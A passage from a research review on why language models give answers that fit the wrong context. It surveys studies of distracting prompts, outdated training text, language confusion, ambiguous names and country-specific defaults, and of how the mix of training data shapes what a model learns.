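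False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a true statement about something else raised the logit of the word it introduced by 3.70 on average, and a false one raised it by 4.72. If the other logits stay the same, these increases multiply the word's odds by about 40 and 112. So even though a random word is enough to raise the logit, meaning affects the size of the increase.

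Entrainment isn't always harmful. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the model's top answer became "Spanish". The added sentence didn't contain the answer, but it showed that the prompt was about literal languages. Real documents also repeat words, so a good predictor should somewhat raise the probability of words that have already appeared. The experiments don't establish how much of the increase is excessive.

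Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that cause the effect. For each type of fact, they trained a set of on-off switches to find a small group of heads whose removal most widened the gap between the correct word's logit and the distracting word's. The groups contained between 30 and 110 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads.

Countering the distraction in questions about capital cities required switching off 36 attention heads. In one test, the prompt falsely stated that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's candidate answers, but fell to 53rd and 68th with the 36 heads switched off. Across the test set, distracting text reduced the correct answer's average lead from 10.76 to 7.69 logits, and switching off the heads raised it to 13.20. Switching them off lowered accuracy on arithmetic,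 spelling correction and translation by at most 3 percentage points.

The search selected heads for widening the gap, and the final lead of 13.20 is larger than the lead without any distraction, so the intervention does more than undo entrainment. The correct capital also ranked first on average even with the heads on. The heads for different types of fact overlapped only partly, so a single set of heads doesn't seem to control distraction in general.

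### From Honda to Japanese

Repetition can't explain "school bus driver", because those words weren't in the prompt. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) studied this kind of error with unrelated pairs of facts. In one prompt, the statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic came before a question about the original language of *A Secret*, a French film. Llama 3 answered "Japanese".

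Cheng and colleagues argue that the model combines a class of answer from the question, here languages, with a feature from the irrelevant sentence, here Honda's home country. They call this class-based misgeneralisation. The same mechanism would combine yellow with a request for an occupation to produce a school bus driver, although they didn't test the leakage prompts.

One experiment combined about 27,600 questions from 39 types of fact with 3,900 irrelevant statements to make 106 million prompts. The irrelevant statements changed 38.3% of Llama 3 8B's answers, though its accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. They changed 48.0% of Mistral 7B's answers, while its accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.3%. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, so measuring accuracy alone would miss most of the influence.

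To check the explanation, Cheng and colleagues examined 500 candidate answers that ranked in a model's top three with the irrelevant statement but outside its top ten without it. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the class the question required, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the irrelevant statement, and 71.0% did both, so the explanation does not account for the other 29%.

The next step was to look inside the network with the logit lens, which takes the vector at an intermediate layer and scores the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. For one prompt given to Llama 3, the leading candidate changed from "languages" in the middle layers to "English" and then, in the final layer, to "Japanese". Across many prompts, the class usually emerged before the specific answer.

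The network also computed both answers at once. Cheng and colleagues disrupted parts of the prompt, then restored the vectors one at a time to see which ones recovered each answer. They found that one path carried information from the question and another from the irrelevant statement. Both paths were active whichever answer the model gave, and the stronger one determined the output. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the paths competed mainly between layers 17 and 24.

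They tested this by blocking attention to the irrelevant statement at just those two layers, in 1,000 prompts where the statement had determined the answer. The average probability of the statement-based answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, and that of the question-based answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. In 465 of the prompts, the output switched to the question-based answer. Blocking attention at two random layers instead lowered the average probability of the statement-based answer only to 21.0%. This is strong evidence that the irrelevant statement helped cause the errors, but more than half of the outputs didn't switch.

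A larger model did only slightly better. The irrelevant statement determined the top answer in about 25% of prompts for Llama 3 8B and 24% for Llama 3 70B. All of these were base models tested on artificial pairs of facts, so the figures don't carry over directly to conversations with assistants.

### Cues that come too late

Models sometimes use the wrong context even when the prompt contains the right cue. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) reports a conversation with Google's Gemini in which John is going fishing and walks over to the bank. Gemini correctly answered that there is water at the bank, but when the user asked whether John could make an ATM transaction at the same bank, it said yes, because most banks have ATMs.

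Their explanation uses the term "race condition" from computing, where it describes a fault that occurs when parallel operations finish in the wrong order. In a transformer, the vector for "bank" starts with no information about fishing. Attention adds that information over several layers. Meanwhile, attention also carries information from "bank" to the words of the question, which the model uses to produce an answer. If this happens before the fishing cue has changed the vector for "bank", the question's words may pick up the financial sense. The vector may be right a few layers later, but the earlier layers have already run and can't use it.

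Lepori and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B with short prompts that contained a cue, an ambiguous word and a yes-or-no question. They also tested whether cues could override known capitals and gender stereotypes. The model had to answer two opposite questions correctly, such as whether the bank was a geographical feature and whether it was a financial institution, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply as they added up to five random sentences from Wikipedia, even though the longest prompts were only about 100 to 200 tokens.

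To see how a word's meaning changed inside a language model, researchers copied the word's vector from different layers into another prompt that asked the same model to describe it. In a text about water, the vector for "spring" at the start of the network produced a description of Spring, a software framework. The vector from layer 6 produced the season, and the one from layer 8 produced a natural source of water. The model used the surrounding words to replace two meanings from other contexts with the right one. Adding irrelevant sentences delayed the change to the right meaning.

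Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and by about layer 20 the internal scores already distinguished questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Blocking attention to the cue reduced accuracy, and blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences improved it, but only in the first half of the network.

In the most direct test, Lepori and colleagues moved the vector for the ambiguous word from a later layer to an earlier one. On a set of prompts where the model had been right 50% of the time, this raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. That improvement is an upper limit, because they tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any worked. No single combination did as well. Random disturbances helped very little, despite roughly 200 attempts per pair, so the search alone doesn't explain the gain. The main results also held for Llama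 2 13B. But timing can't explain every failure, because in some the word never acquired the right meaning at any layer.

### How the explanations fit together

The studies of released models agree that the same mechanisms process relevant and irrelevant text, that an answer forms over many layers, and that interfering with attention can change which context the answer follows. In the previous section's terms, the late-cue account describes a model failing to use a useful cue. In hijacking, entrainment and class-based misgeneralisation, text that should have had little influence has too much.

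The accounts make different predictions about which words cause errors. Entrainment favours words already in the prompt, so it fits the $1,622 case but not "Honda" and "Japanese". Associative memory and class-based misgeneralisation allow an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. The one-layer memory adds up related clues, while Cheng and colleagues argue that a language model first identifies the kind of answer required. Their account better fits the finding that 84.4% of the sampled answers were of the right kind. They also note that a model tends to copy a word of the right class if the prompt contains one, so repetition and class-based combination may work together.

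Researchers also disagree about when and why the wrong context determines the answer. Lepori and colleagues locate the failure in the first half of the network, where the model works out the right meaning too late. Cheng and colleagues find that two fully formed candidates compete until layer 24 of 32, when the stronger one prevails. Both interventions worked, but on different models and tasks, so neither account rules out the other. Running the leakage prompts with the entrainment heads switched off would be a useful test. If the model still answered "school bus driver", repetition would be unlikely to be the main cause of leakage.

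### When a sentence pattern stands for a subject

A sentence's grammatical pattern can also be the misleading cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which have nearly the same sequence of parts of speech. They call such a recurring sequence a syntactic template.

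A sentence template can signal a subject if it is much more common in that subject than elsewhere, just as "flat" signals British text. Suppose a template appears in 10% of geography questions but only 1% of all questions. Seeing it then makes geography ten times as likely as before. If a user asks about food using a template that the model associates with countries, the template can pull the answer toward geography.

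To see whether models learn such links, Shaib and colleagues made a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each category of fact had its own sentence pattern. A sentence about countries might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording was deliberately vague so that it wouldn't reveal the category. The researchers then trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on these sentences. The models were already pretrained, so the experiment tests the effects of further training rather than initial learning from web text.

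In the tests, the models completed facts using either the right category's pattern or one borrowed from another category. The researchers also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same part of speech, and tested a paraphrase with a different structure. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy, first with the right category's pattern and then with the borrowed one.

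| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Borrowing a sentence pattern roughly halved accuracy with the training wording, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. When the pattern was right, replacing words with antonyms barely changed accuracy, even though it changed the sentence's meaning. This supports the claim that sentence structure can outweigh meaning.

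The results with random words are harder to reconcile with it. Those prompts kept the sentence pattern, but accuracy was at most 0.24, so the pattern alone was usually not enough to produce the answer. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a striking example but not a typical result of this experiment.

The design also made the pattern unusually useful. Because the wording was vague and each category had its own pattern, the pattern was the clearest sign of which fact a sentence called for, so relying on it made sense with this training data. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link strongly enough to cause errors, but web text uses many patterns for each subject, so it will usually teach weaker links.

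### Sentence patterns in released models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained themselves, namely OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta. They used templates from FlanV2, a collection of training examples built from fixed phrasings of tasks. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

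They couldn't know exactly which combinations each model had seen in training, so they treated a template as familiar for an input if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced words with synonyms and compared the two groups. For the tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 1.00 to 0.44 and GPT-4o's from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both, and on the sentence task its accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Llama 4 Maverick had memorised the material.

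The method makes some drop likely whatever the cause. The unfamiliar group consists of prompts the model has already got wrong, and replacing a few words with synonyms will often leave them just as hard. A model sensitive to wording for some other reason could show the same gap.

The results of the other tests are also mixed. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on sentence structure should do well with familiar templates even when antonyms or random words destroy the meaning. On the tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 and 0.15 in these tests. GPT-4o came closer, with 0.50 in both, but guessing among the three possible answers would score about 0.33. The results for released models are therefore suggestive, and the training experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur.

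Shaib and colleagues also found that reliance on sentence patterns can make a model's safety refusals less dependable. They could confirm training on the two tasks only for OLMo-2-7B, so they describe their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. They didn't test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and might detect that a question about Paris is really about food.

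## Which contexts do models confuse?

Researchers wrote many of the prompts in the previous experiments to mislead a model, but ordinary questions can cause similar errors when they leave out a date, a software version or a country.

It is harder to tell how much of this confusion comes from overlapping text. Researchers can estimate this by counting the competing versions in the training data, or by naming the right context in the prompt and seeing how many errors disappear. Any errors that remain are more likely to come from missing knowledge.

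### Old and new versions of a page

Llama 2 7B's training text ends in September 2022. But when asked "Who is the current Prime Minister of Japan?", it preferred Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021, according to *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025). The word "current" does little to indicate the date because pages from every year contain it. In the floor example's terms, it multiplies the odds of each date by about one.

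Newer text can also cause wrong answers to questions about the past. In 2019, organisers still planned to hold the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) points out that a model may answer 2021, the year they were postponed to, even when asked about the schedule as it stood in 2019.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tests which version of a page a model has learned best. It uses 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, with one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculates each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low value means the text is close to what the model learned. The paper calls the month with the lowest average perplexity the effective cutoff.

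RedPajama, an open model, had a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. To find out why, researchers searched the training data for near-copies of Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the copies were from before 2023.

The old versions came mainly from Common Crawl. Its captures from 2023 contain many article versions that date back as far as 2016, and deduplication often fails to remove them. In C4, for example, two copies of the same text survived because they differed in white space. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own address but still contained copies from other sites. A model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective cutoff of around January 2020. Olmo 3's rule, which keeps the most recently crawled near-copy, may not exclude old versions, because a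 recent capture can contain old text.

The best evidence that the number of copies matters comes from the Pile, a dataset whose developers included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. All three model families trained on it had an effective cutoff of March 2020. One family, Pythia, also has versions trained on a deduplicated Pile. When Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested these, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Larger models didn't have later cutoffs, as LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters all had their minimum at the same date.

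The mix of old and new copies can therefore explain most of the gap between the stated and effective cutoffs in these models. But the 80% figure is not an error rate, because perplexity covers the whole article, and most sentences stay the same from one version to the next. Whether a model names the wrong prime minister depends on the few passages that changed.

*TiMoE* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on answers. It trained separate small models on text from different periods and, for each question, excluded every model trained on text from after the year the question concerned. This reduced answers inconsistent with that year by roughly 15% on a test of 10,000 questions. The text was sorted by collection date, so each period could still include much older pages. The reduction therefore reflects the removal of newer text, while the effect of older text remains.

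A later test, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), also found early cutoffs, though it measured something different. Models answered 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical program searched for dates after which the scores dropped. OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024 for its model gpt-oss-120b, but the model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before that cutoff.

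Not all models show this gap. Scores for xAI's Grok 4 first dropped in November 2024, its stated cutoff. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one drop in February 2023 and a much larger one in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff.

*LLMLagBench* mostly measures missing knowledge, because a question about a new event usually has no older answer for the model to confuse with the new one. The scores also fall when a model refuses to answer, and refusals by Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 95% after its second drop. The results show that a stated cutoff can still mislead users of models from 2025, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from old copies.

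*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable portion of the questions in widely used factuality tests had outdated answers, so a test may mark a model wrong for giving a current answer. Models can also answer a question correctly but get the date of the fact wrong, as they did with questions about UNESCO's heritage lists in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025). *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether 18 models could match past facts to the right dates, and found shortcomings even in the large ones.

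### Outdated library versions

Programming libraries also change, but old instructions remain correct for anyone who hasn't upgraded. For years, a common answer to the prompt "How do I add a row to a pandas table?" used append, a method in the Python data analysis library pandas. The developers removed append in version 2.0, released in April 2023, and users now need a function called concat instead. If a model suggests append, the code works in version 1.3 but fails in version 2.

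The version number would resolve the ambiguity, but people seldom include it in their first question. They are more likely to paste in the error message after the code fails. The message is a strong cue because that error occurs only in newer versions, which lack the method.

Old tutorials and forum answers probably contribute to such mistakes, since web crawls keep capturing them alongside newer ones. This is an inference from the evidence on dates. *Dated Data* tested encyclopaedia and news text, and *LLMLagBench* tested news, so neither gives an error rate for code.

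A failure rate from a coding benchmark wouldn't identify the cause of the errors. To find it, researchers would need to run the same problems with and without the library version in the prompt. If naming the version fixed an error, the model had learned the right method but had matched the original prompt to the wrong context. If it didn't, the model may never have learned the newer method, or it may have failed to use the version information.

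### Answers in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, which tests whether models reply in the language the user wants. One prompt is "Erklären Sie, wie der Gini-Index berechnet wird", German for "Explain how the Gini index is calculated" (the index is a common measure of inequality). The benchmark covers 15 languages, and a response passes only if every line is in the right language.

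The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B passed a test of answering German prompts in German 31% of the time, and it averaged 46% across all 15 languages. In the same study, its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 99% and GPT-4o averaged 98.9%, so even in 2024 only certain models scored this low.

Marchisio and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. The base models mostly kept to the right language, though they too had learned from web text containing a large amount of English. This suggests that the amount of English on the web doesn't by itself explain why models respond in the wrong language.

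| Model | Base model's pass rate | Instruction-tuned model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The Llama models became much worse during post-training, while Cohere's Command models improved. A training experiment suggests that the language of the post-training examples caused the difference. Marchisio and colleagues began with the base version of Command R, which passed 86.2% of the time. Training it on example answers in English lowered the pass rate to 77.8%, while training it on a mixture with only 10% in other languages raised it to 98.3%.

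Web text can directly explain only a small part of the problem for Llama 3. The base model failed on 5.3% of prompts, and the instruction-tuned model failed on 87.9%. The comparison is imperfect because base models often continue or translate a question instead of answering it, but such a large increase is hard to attribute to data that both models share.

Overlap may matter more when a single foreign word appears in an answer. In a sample of 15 answers, Marchisio and colleagues found nine places where Command R switched from Chinese to English. The model's predictions for the next word were much more spread out at these places, with an average entropy of 1.23 compared with 0.36 elsewhere. In one case, the English word "called" had a 22% chance of being selected. This looks like a mixture of contexts, in which random sampling sometimes picks the less likely language, but nine examples are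 too few to show how common it is.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found the same difference between smaller models. Llama 3 8B often switched to English, while a version with multilingual tuning and the later Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reduced the errors about tenfold, without hurting task performance, using a filter that blocks words from the wrong language as the model writes. The right words must therefore have been among the model's candidates for the next word.

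Small reasoning models had a different version of the problem. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models maths problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 answered in Chinese 77.6% of the time at the easiest of four difficulty levels, but 13.9% at the next.

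This drop probably happened because the model saw too little Chinese in training, since Olmo 3's developers removed non-English pages from its web data. Missing cues can't explain it, because the problem was in Chinese and the instructions named the language, and similar wording in Chinese and English seems an unlikely cause. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, answered in the right language at least 90% of the time in all eight languages, even on the hardest problems. But it never reasoned in Arabic when the problem was in Arabic.

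Switching languages may help a model get the answer right. On problems in Swahili, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 4.5% of the easiest and 35.7% of those at the next level, while the share of its answers in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6%. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solved more problems because it switched to a language it handles better. A user who reads only Swahili might not benefit from a correct answer in another language.

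### One name for several things

The prompt "Provide the founding year of Apple" can only be about the company, since a fruit has no founding year. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) used such prompts in *Behavioral Testing* to see whether six models could work out which meaning of a name the user intended. They chose 49 names that a company shares with something else, such as an animal, fruit, person or place. They first checked that every model could describe both meanings, then asked for a property that pointed to one of them.

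They also repeated each question with the type of thing stated, as in "the founding year of company Apple". The table gives the average accuracy of the six models. A model's preferred meaning is the one it tended to choose when it had no other information.

| Meaning the question required | Type not stated | Type stated |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Other | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Average | 80.0% | 90.5% |

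Stating the type in the prompt lowered the average error rate from 20.0% to 9.5%, so about half the errors came from failing to use the less direct cue in the property. Stating the type removed about 93% of the errors for the preferred meaning, but only 42% for the other meaning.

Some of the remaining errors probably come from missing knowledge. A model may know that Cisco is a town in Texas as well as a company, but not know the town's area. Other errors could come from a strong association with the company that persists even when the prompt rules out the company, and the test can't distinguish between these two causes.

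Sedova and colleagues also found that the preferred meaning tended to have the more popular Wikipedia page. The mixture formula predicts this if popular meanings appear more often in training text. They didn't count the meanings in any model's training data, so Wikipedia popularity is only a stand-in for how often each one appears there.

The test is small. For GPT-4o, stating the type raised accuracy from 88.8% to 94.9%, a difference of six answers out of 98. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current assistants. Short questions about well-known names are also easier than many real ones, in which two people in the same profession may share a name and the question applies equally well to both.

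### Rules from the wrong country

A tenant might write "My landlord will not repair the heat" and ask about the deadline for taking action. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses this as an example of a question with no single right answer. The deadline depends on where the tenant lives, the lease, and when the landlord received notice. If a model gives one deadline without naming a place, its answer assumes a particular legal system without telling the tenant.

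In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured which country's rules models assume. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that would identify a country. They gave the prompts to seven models in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three from Chinese developers. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by the country they assumed.

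When instructed to give a single answer, models assumed US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. But the language of a question is only a weak cue to where the user lives. An English speaker in Ireland or India would get US rules about three times in four, and a Chinese speaker in Germany would get Chinese rules more than half the time.

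These figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use because the models were required to give a single answer. Without that requirement, they often answered English prompts with general principles or compared several countries. The prompts were also noun phrases rather than questions from real users. But the problem does occur in practice. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules to their clients.

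The study can't establish how much of this default comes from web text. The prompts contained no place names, so the models had to rely on the language and on what they had learned about which countries usually go with it. All seven models tended toward the same default, whether their developers were American or Chinese. This suggests a shared cause, plausibly that English web text is disproportionately American. But most of the developers haven't published their training data, the companies that run the models may add hidden instructions about the user's location, and post-training could also strengthen the default.

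Questions from real users produce the same kind of error. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used models on 3,077 such questions, collected from records of chatbot conversations. Assuming a US perspective was among the four most frequent failings. Web search didn't consistently improve the responses. This may be because the search query can leave out the same context as the question, such as the country in a question about heating repairs.

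A model can be more reliable for some places than others even when the prompt names the place. *Place Matters* (2025) asked models legal questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and requested a supporting law for each answer. Every prompt stated the location, but models invented laws more often for some cities than others. This difference could come from missing knowledge of some legal systems rather than from confusion between them. An invented law is not a mismatch if it would be wrong in every country, and the study checked the cited laws rather than the answers.

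*CrossLex* (2026) is better suited to separating the two. It tests models on the laws of China, California and Germany, and some of the wrong options are designed to catch models that mix up jurisdictions or swap their rules. A model that chooses the German rule for a Californian case has learned a real rule but applied it to the wrong jurisdiction.

A model's medical guidance can be both out of date and meant for the wrong country. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The answer relied on outdated US workplace standards and left out that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. They estimate that the model's training data ended in the autumn of 2023, so it could not have included the new limit. The answer could still have noted that rules differ between countries, which would have warned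 European readers to check theirs. This single example does not show how often models give medical advice for the wrong country.

Units and customs cause the same difficulty. The date 4/7 means 4 July in Britain and 7 April in the United States, so a model could put an appointment in the wrong month. The legal tests don't measure how often that happens, because they involve choosing between bodies of rules rather than ways of reading a number.

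### How strong is the evidence?

The ratings below are for the strength of the evidence that overlapping text causes each confusion. A confusion can be well documented even where the evidence for this cause is weak.

| What the model confuses | Usual cue | Is the cue normally in the prompt? | Evidence that overlapping text is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | A year, or a reference to a dated event | Often not, and "current" doesn't identify a year | Strong for which version of a page a model predicts best, but limited for its answers |
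| Software versions | A version number or an error message | Seldom in a first question | Weak, because it is an inference from the evidence on dates |
| Languages | The language of the prompt, or an instruction | Almost always | Weak, because post-training explains most of the failures in the 2024 Llama models |
| Names | The type of thing, or a property that only one meaning has | Usually, but often indirectly | Moderate, from a small test of models from 2024 or earlier |
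| Countries | A place name, a public body or a local term | Often not | Moderate, because seven recent models share the same default but their training data is mostly unpublished |

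## Does more overlap between contexts do harm or help?

One view is that a corpus with less overlap would prevent some of these confusions, because text from a common context crowds out text from a rarer one. A model that reads mostly about American first floors, for example, may never properly learn the British usage. The opposite view is that a model has to see a word or fact in many settings to learn what they have in common (a first floor is always part of a building) and which cues tell them apart (people who write "flat" usually mean the British first floor).

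Both views have experiments behind them, but the experiments changed different things. Imagine a corpus with 1,000 passages about first floors, 800 American and 200 British. Four quantities describe it:

- The total frequency is 1,000 passages.
- The number of contexts is two.
- The balance between contexts is 4 to 1.
- The strength of the cues is how well they distinguish the contexts, such as the factor of 15 for "flat".

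Adding 1,000 American passages would double the total frequency and change the balance to 9 to 1, but leave the number of contexts at two. Deleting "flat" from the British passages would weaken the cues without changing the frequency, the balance or the number of contexts. "More overlap" could mean any of these changes, and they may not have the same effect.

### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch on biographies of invented people, which gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer in stock sentences. The details were random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce them. With no other text in the training data, models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

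In the junk experiment, one eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies. The other seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, far too many for the model to learn. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long. Even so, the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge per parameter. More exposures made up most of the loss. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 3 times less than models given 100 exposures and no junk. The gap shrank to 1.5 times at 600 exposures and 1.3 times at 1,000.

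The loss depends on how varied the junk is as well as how much of it there is. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled the same seven eighths of the data with repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the loss disappeared. This is likely because the model soon memorised those biographies, which then hardly changed its weights, whereas biographies of new people kept changing them. Marking the useful biographies with a special token also recovered most of the loss, so source labels are worth testing as a remedy.

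The useful and junk biographies used the same stock sentences, so their wording overlapped to an extreme degree. But the experiment measured how much the models knew, not whether their wrong answers came from the junk. It is therefore evidence that other text can leave gaps in a model's knowledge, which is only one possible cause of a mismatched response.

### Thresholds in the mixture

Real web text, unlike random biographies, contains patterns that a model can learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and varied the biographies' share of the tokens. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies at shares from 10% to 25%, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given four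 times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy at shares up to 30% but reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had thresholds.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers extended the smallest model's training until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero, so the problem can't have been that it had seen each biography too few times.

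Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who has limited room and takes whatever is worth most for its size. Let r be the biographies' share of the corpus, p the probability of meeting a given fact within the biographies, and F(M) the lowest loss on web text that a model can reach with capacity M, measured in bits. Using one more bit for facts lowers the total loss by r·p. Using it for web text lowers the loss by (1 − r) times the slope of F, written −F′(M). Storing facts becomes worthwhile only when

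r·p > (1 − r)·(−F′(M)).

Below that point, the best use of every bit is to learn more about web text, so the model stores no biographies at all. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so each further bit spent there gains less and the facts become competitive sooner. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as M to the power −α, the lowest frequency at which the model learns a fact is proportional to

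1 / M^(α+1).

In a test with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the measured exponent was 1.152, while the predicted exponent was 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

The theory also explains why discarding data can help. In one 410-million-parameter model, using half of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 37%, because each remaining person appeared more often. Using 62.5% of them left accuracy near zero.

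These results seem to conflict with the junk experiment, in which more exposures recovered most of the loss. The results may differ because random junk contains little that a model can learn, so the model eventually uses its capacity for the useful facts, whereas web text always contains something else to learn. The proof also assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information. It describes contexts competing for the model's capacity and doesn't cover contexts that give different answers to the same question.

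### A common answer in place of a rare one

When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian but would fit the question without the word "African". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They tested it by training models on two groups of artificial statements that shared some wording. Each statement also contained a cue specific to its group and that group's answer. The researchers made one group 2 to 100 times as common as the other.

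They measured how often a model gave the common answer when the cue called for the rare one, divided by how often it gave the common answer correctly. This relative error rate R rose with the popularity ratio P according to

R = a · log(P / P₀),

where a and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The rate also rose when the cue made up a smaller part of the prompt. After further training on statements in ordinary language, models had error rates that differed from the formula's predictions by 8% on average.

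The cue determined the correct answer in every case, so a predictor that used it fully would make no errors at any ratio. These errors therefore come from failing to use the cue, not from real ambiguity. The ratio matters because a model that ignores the cue gives the answer that most often follows the shared words.

But raising the ratio also meant that the common answer followed a greater variety of cues, because the common group consisted of many different statements with the same answer. A model could reasonably have learned that the cue made no difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to overgeneralisation from the popular statements. Training on one answer in many settings may therefore make a model worse at producing a rarer answer that appears in only a few.

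Models show a similar pattern on ordinary questions. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that when models answer incorrectly, they tend to name something more popular than the right answer or more often mentioned alongside the subject of the question. A model asked who directed a film may name a better-known director. This is only a correlation, though, and the model may never have learned the right name.

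### What varied contexts teach

The case for overlap starts from the fact that related sources have something in common. If a model learns from several at once, it can learn the common part from all the data instead of from a fraction of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, compare one model trained on K sources with K separate models, each trained on one source. They derive an upper limit on the error in each case, and the limit for joint training is smaller by the factor

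√(1 − ((K − 1)/K) · β),

where β is the similarity of the sources, from 0 to 1. With ten sources and a similarity of 0.5, joint training lowers the limit by 26%. The formula compares guarantees, so the actual improvement may be different.

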